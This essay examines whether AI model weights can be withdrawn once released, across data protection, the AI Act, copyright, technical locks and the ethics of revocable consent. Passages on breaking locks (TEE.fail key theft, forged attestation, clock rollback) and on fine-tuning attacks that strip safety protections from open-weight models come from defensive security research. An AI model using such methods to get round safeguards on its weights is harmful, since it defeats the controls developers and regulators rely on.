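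Any such order must be proportionate. The authority can consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether there is a less drastic remedy, such as retraining. Suppose a company trained a large speech model on a billion clips, and 7,200 of them were Renata's. An authority would probably have the company remove her clips, and might have it retrain the model, before considering deleting the whole model. It would have much less reason to spare an adapter trained only on her voice.

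Who runs the model afterwards can matter. If the developer runs it and the model still contains personal data, an order to erase that data also stops the developer from using the data in the service. Even without an order, the unlawful training may affect whether the service is lawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interests, its lack of any right to the original data counts against it. The EDPB leaves authorities to decide case by case how far the original breach affects the service's lawfulness.

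Open-weight models are more often run by someone other than their developer. Suppose a French company trains a voice model on recordings it had no right to use, and a Dutch game studio downloads the weights. If the model still contains personal data, the studio may be a controller in its own right. The authority should then assess both companies, including whether the studio made an "appropriate assessment" of the model's origin.

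The studio should have asked where the data came from, whether it came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator had already found an infringement. It can't claim ignorance of a public ruling against the French company. The authority may expect a more detailed check where the studio's use creates greater risks for the people in the training data. A supplier's declaration that an AI system complies with data protection law, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, can count in the studio's favour but is not conclusive. Technical limits on extracting personal data from the model can also help if the studio cannot bypass them, but it can usually bypass a filter supplied with downloaded weights.

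This is the closest that European data protection law comes to an order that binds whoever holds a copy. A ruling against one developer puts every business that later uses the model in Europe on notice, but the authority still has to find each business and assess its conduct separately. The French company may have to notify the studio under Article 19, but can do so only if it knows who downloaded the file. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal use, so Emil could run the model at home without checking anything, although he would probably lose that exemption if he published a merge of it.

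If the developer makes the model anonymous after unlawful training, however, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the original breach should not affect its later use. A company could therefore keep a profitable model that it built with data it had no right to, which is what Slaughter wanted to prevent. The authority can still take action over the training itself. A developer facing an erasure order has a strong incentive to argue that its weights contain no personal data, though the EDPB warns that merely asserting anonymity is not enough.

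### When an anonymous model becomes personal data again

Even if a developer wins that argument, the result may not last. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft open for comment until 30 October, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, data is anonymous for a particular holder if that holder has at most an insignificant chance of identifying someone by means it is reasonably likely to use. The same file can therefore be anonymous for a small studio and personal data for a company that owns a matching database.

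A developer that publishes weights has to consider everyone who might get them, which can include criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. A licence term that forbids people to extract personal data is not enough. The European Data Protection Board does not treat such a term as a legal prohibition, because the parties can revise or ignore it, and accepts it only as a supplement to technical protection.

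Identification also tends to become easier as techniques improve and more information about people becomes available. The EDPB says that once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data "should again be considered personal", and the controller is accountable for processing it. It recommends that organisations reassess anonymised data from time to time. But a company that finds a new risk in weights it published three years ago can do nothing about the copies others already hold.

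Brännvall and colleagues, of the Swedish research institute RISE, put this problem to the EDPB in the consultation. They imagine a company that tests its weights against every known attack and then publishes them. A few years later, somebody describes a stronger attack. The guidelines require developers to consider "reasonably foreseeable technological developments", but the researchers ask how anyone should do that for a release that cannot be withdrawn.

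They suggest that the developer could test the model against a stronger attacker than the developer expects, such as one who already knows a lot about the people in the data. This leaves a margin for attackers with better information or more computing power, but perhaps not for a new kind of attack. Differential privacy would also protect against new kinds of attack, but it would make the model somewhat less accurate. Giving the weights only to a trusted partner still leaves some risk, because the partner might later obtain the information it needs to identify people, perhaps from somebody else's data breach.

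A file has no retirement date, so the risk keeps accumulating. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that someone finds an attack strong enough to make a model's training data personal again. For a hosted model that the company deletes after two years, the chance that this happens in time to matter is about 10%. For weights that people keep for ten years, it is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

The 5% is only an illustration. A hospital that downloaded such a model in 2026 could be processing personal data in 2033 without having changed anything, and might not know about the attack that caused this. It would then need a legal ground for using the model, or have to stop.

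### "Withdrawal" and "recall" in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act does not depend on personal data. It defines withdrawal and recall separately in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from being "made available on the market". Recall is "any measure aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of a system that deployers already have, or "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it.

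Withdrawal in this sense is future-only, because it stops new supply. Recall is closer to a stop-use withdrawal. It doesn't have to involve erasure, because a disabled system can stay on a disk. "Return" means little for a file, since a person can send it back and keep a copy. Both definitions cover measures that aim at a result, even if they don't achieve it. The Act defines a deployer as somebody who uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition of recall doesn't extend to hobbyists.

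These definitions cover AI systems, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. For the general-purpose models inside them, *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act doesn't define those words separately for models, so it is natural to use the definitions for systems. Although this is called a request, a provider that ignores it risks a fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

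The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that banned nudification apps, postponed many duties for high-risk systems but did not change this date. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may find it harder to act against them before then.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical talks with companies a "first tool of choice". Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases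 the Commission could "withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. For a model on OpenAI's own servers, a recall would work much like the shutdown that followed the American export controls.

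A recall would work very differently for open weights. Suppose a company in Lyon publishes a model, 50,000 people download it, and the Commission requests a recall because the model helps beginners attack hospitals. The company can delete its own page and ask Hugging Face to remove other copies. That would satisfy a request to withdraw the model, even if mirrors remained elsewhere. For a recall, the company could warn the business users it knows, publish a safer version, end licences where their terms allow, and ask everybody else to delete the file, but it could not disable copies that other people held.

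The company would still have a good argument that it had complied, because these are all measures "aiming to" take the model out of service. If a recall were read to require that the copies stop running, the company would be punished for not doing something impossible. Publishing weights in Europe would also become extremely risky, and legislators would probably have said so if they had wanted that. On the more natural reading, though, the Commission could close the case with most of the 50,000 copies still working.

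Article 93 applies to providers and gives the Commission no power over the 50,000 holders. Authorities can act separately against a business that has built an AI system on the model. National regulators supervise most such systems, but the amendment puts the AI Office in charge of many whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the model. The AI Office can order corrective action for these systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The AI Office would have to identify each system first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate for its enforcement work.

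The recital explaining the nudification ban in the 2026 amendment says that providers should correct observed misuse where this is reasonable, taking into account how they released the system, "such as open-source releases". A developer may therefore owe less after an open release because it gave up control. The recital offsets this by calling for adequate safeguards before release, including against foreseeable ways of getting around them "without significant technical modification". But people can remove safeguards from open weights by fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant modification.

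### Whether the weights are copies of other people's works

Copyright law could reach further, because a copyright owner can act against anyone who makes an infringing copy, including people who never dealt with the developer. If a model's weights contain a copy of a song, anyone who copies the weights may also be copying the song. In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether weights contain copies of the works used in training.

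| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty Images v Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Munich Regional Court, 11 November 2025 | High Court in London, 4 November 2025 |
| Works | The lyrics of nine German songs | Photographs |
| Models | OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are hosted | Stable Diffusion, which is open-weight |
| Evidence | Simple prompts made the models produce the lyrics largely word for word | Getty accepted that the model did not store its photographs |
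| Decision | The models contain copies of the lyrics they memorised | The model is not an "infringing copy" |
| Appeal | OpenAI could appeal | The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 |

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, argued that a model which can reproduce a text on request must have stored it. The Munich court agreed, reasoning that lyrics spread across the weights as numbers are still stored, just as a compressed music file stores a song in a form that nobody can read. The court held that Germany's copyright exception for text and data mining allows copies made for analysis, but not a lasting copy inside the model.

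Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training happened in Britain. It argued instead that Stability AI had imported an infringing copy into the UK by making the weights available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" under British copyright law can be intangible, such as a file of weights. But she held that a model that has never contained a copy of a photograph cannot be an infringing copy of it, even if the developer copied the photograph during training.

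The rulings conflict less than they seem to. A language model had memorised nine famous texts, while nobody proved that an image model had memorised Getty's pictures. Both results are consistent with the view that a model's weights contain copies of the works it can reproduce, not all the works it learned from. The appeals could overturn that view, particularly if a higher court decides that weights are not a copy of a text even when a machine can reconstruct the text from them.

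Under the Munich court's reasoning, a copyright owner could also ask for a model to be destroyed. German copyright law allows owners to demand that an infringer destroy unlawful copies in its possession and recall those it has distributed, unless this would be disproportionate. GEMA won an injunction, an order for information and a finding that OpenAI owes damages, but no order to destroy a model. A court would probably hesitate to destroy GPT-4 over nine songs if OpenAI could stop it from reproducing them. If the weights were open, the developer could not add a filter to copies that other people hold, so an owner would have a stronger argument for a recall, though the recall would be less likely to work. British courts can also order the delivery and destruction of infringing copies, but under the London court's reasoning the weights are not an infringing copy.

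American law also allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of the equipment used to make them. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for such an order covering all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles.

The largest American settlement required much less. Authors had sued Anthropic over books it downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two collections, along with any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. Because the ruling was against the library and not the models, Anthropic did not have to destroy or retrain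 any Claude model. Claude does not need the deleted files to run, so the settlement did not help authors who wanted their books out of it.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

Italy's action against DeepSeek shows how far an order can reach when a model is offered both as a service and as a download. The Chinese company published the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence on 20 January 2025, and also offered the model through a website and a popular app. On 28 January the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal ground, whether it stored the data in China, and what it had used to train its models. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day.

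DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered the two companies behind the service to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

The order did not cover the weights, which stayed on Hugging Face. Anyone in Italy could still download R1, or one of six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on its outputs. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and takes up about 3 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service on 29 January, the day the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. DeepSeek's version of R1 followed Chinese censorship on some questions, and in February the American company Perplexity published a fine-tuned version that answered them.

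The Garante's order against DeepSeek was meant to protect people whose conversations were going to servers in China. The published weights solved that problem for anyone who ran R1 on their own laptop, since they sent DeepSeek nothing, so these copies did not undermine the order. The order was weak because it depended on a company that denied having to obey it. Removing the app from the two stores stopped most new installations, but people who already had it could keep using it as long as DeepSeek kept serving them.

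The weights would matter much more if the Garante objected to how DeepSeek had trained R1. It could order DeepSeek to erase the model, but DeepSeek could ignore that order too. Italian businesses that run R1 themselves would be better targets. Under the EDPB's approach, they should have checked the model's origin, and the Garante's unanswered questions about training data were public. The EDPB also cites a provision of Italy's data protection code that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules. A bank in Milan would probably take R1 off its servers after such a ruling. The Garante would have no practical way to find out whether a student in Milan had deleted the model, and the GDPR would not require deletion if the student used it only privately.

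## Technical ways to keep distributed copies revocable

DeepSeek published R1 without a lock, so nobody can switch off the copies that people in Italy have saved. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw copies later has to build in a way to do so before releasing the first one.

The paper *OML* sets two conditions for models that people can run on their own machines only with the owner's authorisation. Holders must not be able to extract a version that works without authorisation, and they must not be able to forge the authorisation. Encrypting the model meets the first condition while the file sits on a disk, but the condition is harder to meet when the model runs, because the computer needs the unencrypted weights for its calculations.

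### Encrypted weights and protected hardware

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that does this for model weights. It encrypts each table of weights with its own random key and encrypts those keys with a master key. The program that loads the model can request the master key from a server, which first checks conditions the owner has written into the file. To withdraw the model, the owner tells the server to stop giving out the master key. Encryption added only 99 kilobytes to the file of an 8-billion-parameter model, but loading it with the software library PyTorch took 25 seconds instead of 0.4.

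On an ordinary computer, withdrawal under this scheme is future-only if the holder is dishonest. Once the master key arrives, the decrypted weights are in the computer's memory, and its owner can save them to a new file. Zhu and colleagues designed the format to stop an attacker who has the file but not the keys.

Homomorphic encryption also lets a computer calculate with weights that stay encrypted, but it is extremely slow. Zhu and colleagues report that even a model with about 100 million parameters needs several minutes for one pass. A language model normally makes one pass for each token it writes, so at three minutes a pass, a 100-token reply would take five hours.

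Protected hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that keeps a program's memory encrypted and out of reach of the operating system and the machine's administrators. On recent Nvidia systems it covers the main processor, the graphics processors that run the model and the connections between them, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how a developer can use it to run a model on a customer's premises:

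1. The developer encrypts the weights, builds the software that will run them, and specifies which hardware and software may receive the key.
2. The customer starts that software in the protected part of its own machine.
3. A checking service sends the machine a new random number. The machine returns signed evidence of what hardware and software it is running, tied to that number so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
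4. The service compares the evidence with the developer's requirements.
5. If they match, a key service sends the key into the protected memory, and the model starts.

The customer can't read the weights, and the developer can't see the prompts or replies. If the developer disables the decryption key, the model fails to decrypt the next time it starts, according to Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. This stop-use withdrawal works without the customer's cooperation. A model already running may continue until it restarts, unless its software must regularly request the key again.

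The developer could also destroy every copy of the key. The encrypted files would still be on customers' disks, but nobody could read them. This comes close to erasure, even for backups the developer doesn't know about, provided nobody has already extracted the weights.

The protection slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Google already offers its Gemini models in preview on customers' own premises, and Nvidia says its protected hardware can run them there.

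### Breaking the lock

But customers have the machine in their own building and can take it apart. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the design does not protect against physical attack or side channels (indirect clues such as timing or power use). In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's protected hardware. A device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's memory and its processor, could recover secret keys. Someone who steals the key that a machine uses to sign its evidence could fake step 3 and receive the weights on an unprotected computer.

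Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites a RAND report that calls for protection against physical attacks when a model is dangerous enough for governments to want to steal it. A hospital has much less reason to attack its own server and would risk losing its contract and being sued. The lock is therefore more useful with a few known customers than with the public. If each customer independently has a 0.1% chance of extracting and sharing the weights, there is a 95% chance that none of 50 customers does. Once one customer does, disabling keys has no effect on the unlocked copies.

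### Keys that expire

Disabling a key also has no effect on a machine that never requests it again. With an expiring key, the machine stops unless somebody renews its permission, so the developer can withdraw a copy by letting that permission expire.

Some proposals apply this idea to chips instead of models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work as temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a set amount of computation. When that runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that governments could use such licences as a "pause button" for AI development, and warns that people may try to forge them.

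Refusing to renew a chip's licence is a crude way to withdraw one model, because it would stop everything else on the chip too. The holder could also move an unencrypted model to a chip without the lock. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) instead proposes using a computer's security hardware to tie licensed weights to one device, so that a copy of the file would not work on another.

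An expiry date is only as reliable as the clock the machine checks it against. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested expiring, digitally signed updates on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The updates were collections of documents for a language model to consult, but a model's permission to run could work the same way. The device checked expiry dates against its own clock, so an owner who could set the clock back might make an expired update valid again.

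The device also kept a list of revoked signing keys, but the first version of the software checked only the key that an update named against that list. It accepted a signature from any key it had ever trusted, so an update signed with a revoked key could pass by naming the current one. The researchers found this in review and fixed it. A similar mistake in a model's lock would let people keep using permissions that the developer believed it had withdrawn.

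### A 30-day key in a hospital

Suppose Renata's company supplies a hospital with an encrypted speech model that reads letters aloud, in her voice, to patients who can't see well. The model runs in protected hardware with a key that expires after 30 days. On day 3 Renata withdraws her consent, and the company marks the key so nobody can renew it.

The hospital's copy can run for another 27 days, but if the machine has to request the key each time the model starts, a restart on day 10 would end its use. The company should also tell the hospital to stop at once, since on day 3 both may have lost their legal ground for using her voice. If the message gets lost or the hospital ignores it, the voice will still stop on day 30. Recordings the hospital has already made will still play.

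A shorter key would help Renata but make the hospital more vulnerable to failures. Call the key's lifetime *T* and the time after which the machine tries to renew it *R*. If the renewal fails because of a broken connection, the hospital has *T* − *R* days to fix it. After a withdrawal, the copy can run for:

at least *T* − *R* days, and at most *T* days

If the key lasts 30 days and the machine renews it on day 20, the hospital has 10 days to repair a failed connection, but a withdrawal needs between 10 and 30 days to take effect. If the key lasts one day and the machine renews it every 12 hours, a withdrawal takes effect within a day, but the hospital has only 12 hours to repair the connection.

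Now suppose Renata is happy with the arrangement, but the company goes bankrupt on day 12 and its key service closes. The hospital loses the model by day 30, although nobody has withdrawn consent. In Nvidia's design, the model won't start if the key service is unavailable, because otherwise a customer could keep a withdrawn model by disconnecting from the service. The hospital can replace Renata's voice with another, but losing a model that helps doctors read scans could put patients at risk. The hospital could ask for an independent agent to hold a spare key and take over renewals if the company closes. The agent would also need a record of who has withdrawn, or it might bring back a voice that the company had switched off.

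The company could also misuse the switch, for example by refusing to renew the key unless the hospital pays double. An intruder who took over the key service could cut off every customer at once, and Nvidia lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover. A government could order the company to cut off hospitals in another country. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic had such a switch, though Anthropic did not have one.

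A contract could require the independent agent to approve any refusal to renew, and allow refusal only if the voice's owner withdraws, the terms are breached or the model has a dangerous fault. This would protect the hospital from being pressured to pay more, without delaying Renata much. Nvidia's design also lets the key system run on the customer's premises, so it depends less on an outside connection. But if the hospital can block the company's instructions to that system, the company may be unable to withdraw the model. A hospital that can't accept anyone outside being able to interrupt its model shouldn't take a revocable copy.

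### Keeping part of the model on a server

The developer can also give the hospital most of a model and keep a necessary part on its own server. Suppose the model has 32 layers. For each token, the hospital's computer runs the first 28, sends 4,096 numbers (about 8 KB at 2 bytes each) to the server, and waits for the server to run the last four. The delay is a bigger problem than the amount of data. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 500-token reply takes 25 seconds longer.

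Every copy stops working as soon as the developer switches off the server, so this method allows fast stop-use withdrawal. But the holder can record the missing layers' inputs and outputs, then use them to train replacements. This is distillation again, applied to a smaller part of the model. The developer can make it harder by keeping more layers, but if it keeps most of them, the model is nearly a hosted one and the hospital gains little from having the rest.

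*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a lock that doesn't need the constant exchange. The owner locks the model and separately stores a key made up of the positions and values of selected weights. A holder who received the key even once on an ordinary computer could put those weights back and save the complete model. For the copy to remain revocable, the key would have to stay in protected hardware.

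### Weights that resist further training

Some researchers try to make weights that people can run but can't easily modify. This doesn't achieve any of the three grades of withdrawal, because holders can keep using their copies, but it can reduce the number of derived versions that someone later has to trace.

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) did this at Apple in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, using a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running a model can discard each layer's intermediate results after the next layer has used them. During training, it has to keep or recalculate them to work out how to change the weights. The researchers replaced one block in each layer with a chain of 140 to 150 thin layers that gave nearly the same results. This makes training take much more memory or computation but has less effect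 on running the model.

They tested the lock on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. To reach the locked model's best result, an ordinary model needed 4.8 times less training text. The locked model also needed a third more calculation for each piece of text:

4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4

Fine-tuning the locked model to that level therefore took at least 6.4 times as much computation, and it never reached the ordinary model's best result. But a fine-tune that used to cost $100 would still be affordable at $640. The lock also reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 40.3% to 36.8%. Someone with enough money could convert the thin layers back into ordinary ones and publish the result, so nobody else would have to pay. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that no lock can stop a person who can afford to distil the whole model.

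*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a way to let authorised people fine-tune a model while hindering everyone else. The developer trains only a secret subset of the weights, and anyone without a list of those weights gets poor results from further training. Someone who has been given the list still has it after the developer withdraws their permission.

Earlier defences have done poorly in independent tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five with added protection against tampering. The goal was to make each model answer harmful requests without losing more than 10% of its score on a general test. The best attack brought every model above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full and convincing harmful answer. TAR, which Che and colleagues also tested, reduced the worst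 result by 0.12, but the protected model's accuracy on the general test was 18%, against about 45% for the unprotected one.

The defences did better against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. One carefully tuned defence reduced a model's post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07. The defences may therefore help against careless fine-tuning, if not against a determined attacker. Hossain and colleagues did not test Apple's lock, but they cite a review in which developers often claimed that their defences resisted thousands of training steps, while the best defence withstood only several hundred in outside tests. Apple's figure also comes from the lock's inventors.

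In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filter dangerous subjects out of the training data. This leaves no hidden knowledge for further training to bring back, but the developer has to decide what to filter out before training.

### Tracing copies

Zhu and colleagues call watermarking "inherently passive", because a mark like the one in Mistral's leaked model doesn't prevent anyone from using a copy. But if the mark leads the developer to someone who holds a copy, the developer can demand that they stop using it. A mark may therefore help the developer carry out a stop-use withdrawal through a contract or a court.

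A watermark is something the developer adds on purpose, such as secret prompts that each trigger a fixed, strange answer. The developer can send those prompts to a service it suspects of using its model. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving each answer by accident, the chance of five independent matches would be 1 in 10 billion. A fingerprint can also be an unintended pattern that training left in the weights.

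A mark that consists of a secret answer to a secret prompt often survives light fine-tuning, but longer training can overwrite it, and merging the model with another can weaken it because the other model never learned it. Distillation usually doesn't transfer it, since the person collecting outputs has no reason to send the secret prompt. A statistical pattern in all of a model's text is more likely to pass to the distilled model, but rewriting the text before training can weaken it.

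A lineage test asks whether one model descends from another, and can work even if the developer never added a mark. The simplest version treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 means exactly the same direction, and unrelated models usually score near 0. If fine-tuning adds a change that is a fraction *s* of the base model's size, in an unrelated direction, the score is:

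1 ÷ √(1 + *s*²)

When *s* is 5%, the score is 0.999, so the fine-tune is easy to recognise. Averaging two such fine-tunes of the same base, as Emil did, barely changes the score. A distilled model can start from completely different weights, so this test won't connect it to the original.

People can also disguise a copy. Sakamoto and colleagues describe ways to change a model's weights without changing its answers, such as multiplying one set of weights by 10 and dividing the next by 10 where the model's design allows it. These changes would make a simple comparison unreliable, but a tester who knows about them can reverse them. The test also needs the suspect model's weights, which a company running a hosted model won't normally provide.

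A developer who widely uses even a very accurate test can falsely accuse many people. A test that wrongly flags one unrelated model in a thousand would flag about 2,000 on Hugging Face alone.

A registry avoids guesswork if people record what they have made. Sharif, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, proposes digital signatures for training data, for full and compressed weights, and for individual outputs. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* describes a licence generator that gives every licence its own identifier. With these records, a developer could trace its base model to the software firm using Emil's merge, but someone hiding a copy can leave it out of the registry. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that the descriptions people now publish with models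 don't support this kind of tracing well enough.

### Delaying the release of weights

Because no lock is certain to hold, some developers delay releasing the weights. In a staged release, a developer publishes smaller or less capable versions first and watches what people do with them. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes between February and November. It couldn't take back a published size, but it could have withheld the next one.

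With access by application, a developer gives the weights only to people it has approved. The developer then has a list of holders to contact, but any of them can leak the file, as happened with LLaMA. Özcan and colleagues recommend that developers release advanced models more openly only as they gather evidence that the risks can be controlled. Gradual release gives developers time to find faults while they can still withdraw the model.

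With hosted fine-tuning, customers send training examples and the developer trains and runs the new model on its own server. Customers can make only the changes that the service allows. The developer can later switch off or delete both the base model and the fine-tune, so all three grades remain possible. Hossain and colleagues point out that customers can disguise harmful training examples to get past the developer's checks. If the developer discovers this later, it can still delete the fine-tune.

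### What open release would lose

People often choose open weights because nobody can take them back. In July 2026, 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, signed a letter defending open models. According to Falconer's *Open weights and sovereign AI* (2026), a guide from a software vendor, the letter argues that these models strengthen security, speed up innovation and let countries and companies control their own AI. A model with an expiring key would not give them that control. A scientist repeating a 2026 experiment in 2031 would need the same weights, and might find that the key had expired or the company had closed. Protected hardware would also prevent researchers from examining the weights.

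This is a good reason not to lock every open model, but a locked copy can still be better than a hosted one. *Reclaiming "Open AI"* (2024) objects that the owner of a hosted model can filter what users send, alter the replies or change the model without asking them. A hospital with a locked copy can keep its patients' data on its own machines and, if the contract allows, use the same version until the key expires.

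A developer can also lock only the part of a model that somebody is likely to withdraw. Zhu and colleagues' format can encrypt some of a model's weights and leave the rest readable. Renata's company could leave its base speech model open for research and lock only her adapter. A stranger could still use some of her audiobooks to train another adapter for the open model, and her company's key would not control that one.

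## Is consent valid if it cannot be taken back?

A lock could have preserved Renata's power to change her mind, but in the earlier example her company published her adapter without one, as her contract allowed. Some people would say that she never validly consented to publication at all. Their argument has three premises:

1. Consent permits a use only while the person who gave it can withdraw it.
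2. A person can withdraw consent only if someone can in fact stop the use.
3. Once copies are out of reach, nobody can stop their use.

If all three are true, Renata's permission ends as soon as strangers have the file. Nobody could then validly consent to any deployment that creates copies that can't be recalled, including the release of open weights.

Pistilli and Trevelin call their version of this argument the temporality problem. Ordinary consent is limited in time. A patient agrees to one operation, not to every operation the surgeon may later want to perform. A model trained on somebody's data has no such end point. The data's influence persists in the weights, developers keep training the model, and its outputs spread and may become training data for other models. They call the weakening link between the original permission and these later uses "consent decay". They conclude that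 revocable consent becomes "problematic at best and meaningless at worst", and call for new legal and ethical approaches to consent.

Suppose Renata is delighted with the adapter and never regrets publishing it. The stricter argument's three premises still imply that the 4,000 people who downloaded it are using her voice without valid permission, only because she could not have stopped them if she had wanted to. That is hard to believe, so at least one premise must be wrong or too broad.

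### Permissions, promises and gifts

People often agree to things they can't take back. Someone who gives a friend a bicycle can't demand it back next year, and someone who sells a house can't cancel the sale because they regret it. A patient can't undo a finished operation, and the writer of a published letter can't make its readers forget it.

These cases are final for different reasons. *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) explains that a permission releases another person from a duty. A promise creates a duty for the person who makes it, and *Promises and Consent* (Heir, 2025) notes that this person cannot readily revoke it. A gift or sale transfers the right itself, so the former owner has nothing left to withdraw. The patient gave only a permission and could have withdrawn it until the surgeon finished and there was no more cutting to forbid.

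The premise that consent must be revocable is therefore more plausible for permissions than for promises or transfers. In her contract, Renata might permit the company to use her voice, promise not to withdraw for two years, and transfer ownership of the recordings. If she withdrew her permission after six months, she would be breaking her promise and might owe damages, but the company would not necessarily be entitled to keep using her voice.

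It is less obvious why permissions should be revocable. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) compares a rule under which a person's latest word counts with one under which their first consent is final, as a promise would be. Dougherty argues that the first rule serves people better because they learn more over time, revise their values and sometimes agree to things foolishly. It is also easier to follow, since asking what someone wants now is more reliable than remembering what they said last month. Dougherty rejects the common answer that respecting a person's autonomy means following their present wishes, because a person held to their own past decision is still governing themselves.

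For a downloaded voice, these two reasons support different conclusions. Renata can't foresee what thousands of strangers will do with her adapter, so she has an unusually strong interest in being able to change her mind. But a stranger can read the licence in a minute and has no easy way to ask her what she wants today. A public register of withdrawals would solve much of that problem.

Dougherty makes an exception for some binding contracts, where one side relies heavily on the permission and the other loses little by being held to it. Many landlords, for example, cannot evict a tenant at will. The notice periods on voice marketplaces protect publishers for a similar reason. Someone who saved Renata's adapter to play a joke on a colleague cannot claim the same protection.

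*Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) defends a stricter view of consent involving the body. In a 2013 video, a frightened woman on a canyon swing begs her boyfriend not to push her off the cliff, but he does. She later said that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he had. Sun argues that he still wronged her, because she could not have known beforehand how she would feel at the edge, and because nobody has the authority to deny their future self the power to protect their own body.

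Sun's claim does not support the argument against open release. Sun limits the claim to bodies and accepts that consent about property, such as a gift, can be irrevocable. Even for bodies, Sun holds that consent meant to be irrevocable is valid until the person revokes it, provided they knew enough to give ordinary consent. If the same rule applied to voices, the people who used Renata's adapter before she objected would have done nothing wrong.

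A voice model is hard to classify as body or property. When a stranger uses Renata's to generate an audiobook, nothing happens to her body, and the use resembles borrowing something she owns. A fake sexual video does not touch her body either, but she may well experience it as a violation. Sun's reasons for keeping consent revocable are much stronger for such videos, and a contract that permanently licensed them would be very hard to defend.

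Renata's consent may settle for good whether the company was allowed to publish the adapter, but it doesn't have to settle what a stranger may do with the file in ten years. Dougherty thinks it can be permissible to give somebody a fashionable tattoo that she will later regret, provided she enjoys it for long enough. Publishing an adapter is similar in that one finished act has lasting effects. But nobody does anything further to the tattooed person once the tattoo is finished, while every new recording in Renata's voice is a new act that someone could have chosen not to do.

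### Withdrawing what nobody can stop

A person can withdraw consent without having the power to prevent what they are refusing, contrary to the second premise. In the canyon swing case, the woman could not stop her boyfriend from pushing her, but she had clearly told him not to, and that is why viewers were angry with him. If withdrawal counted only when someone could enforce it, anyone strong enough to ignore a refusal could invalidate it.

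Consent and its withdrawal change what other people are allowed to do. If Renata announces that nobody may use her voice any more, every copy will still work, but anyone who hears the announcement and keeps using a copy is now acting against her wishes. Some people will stop for that reason alone, and others because their employer, their customers or a website's moderators object.

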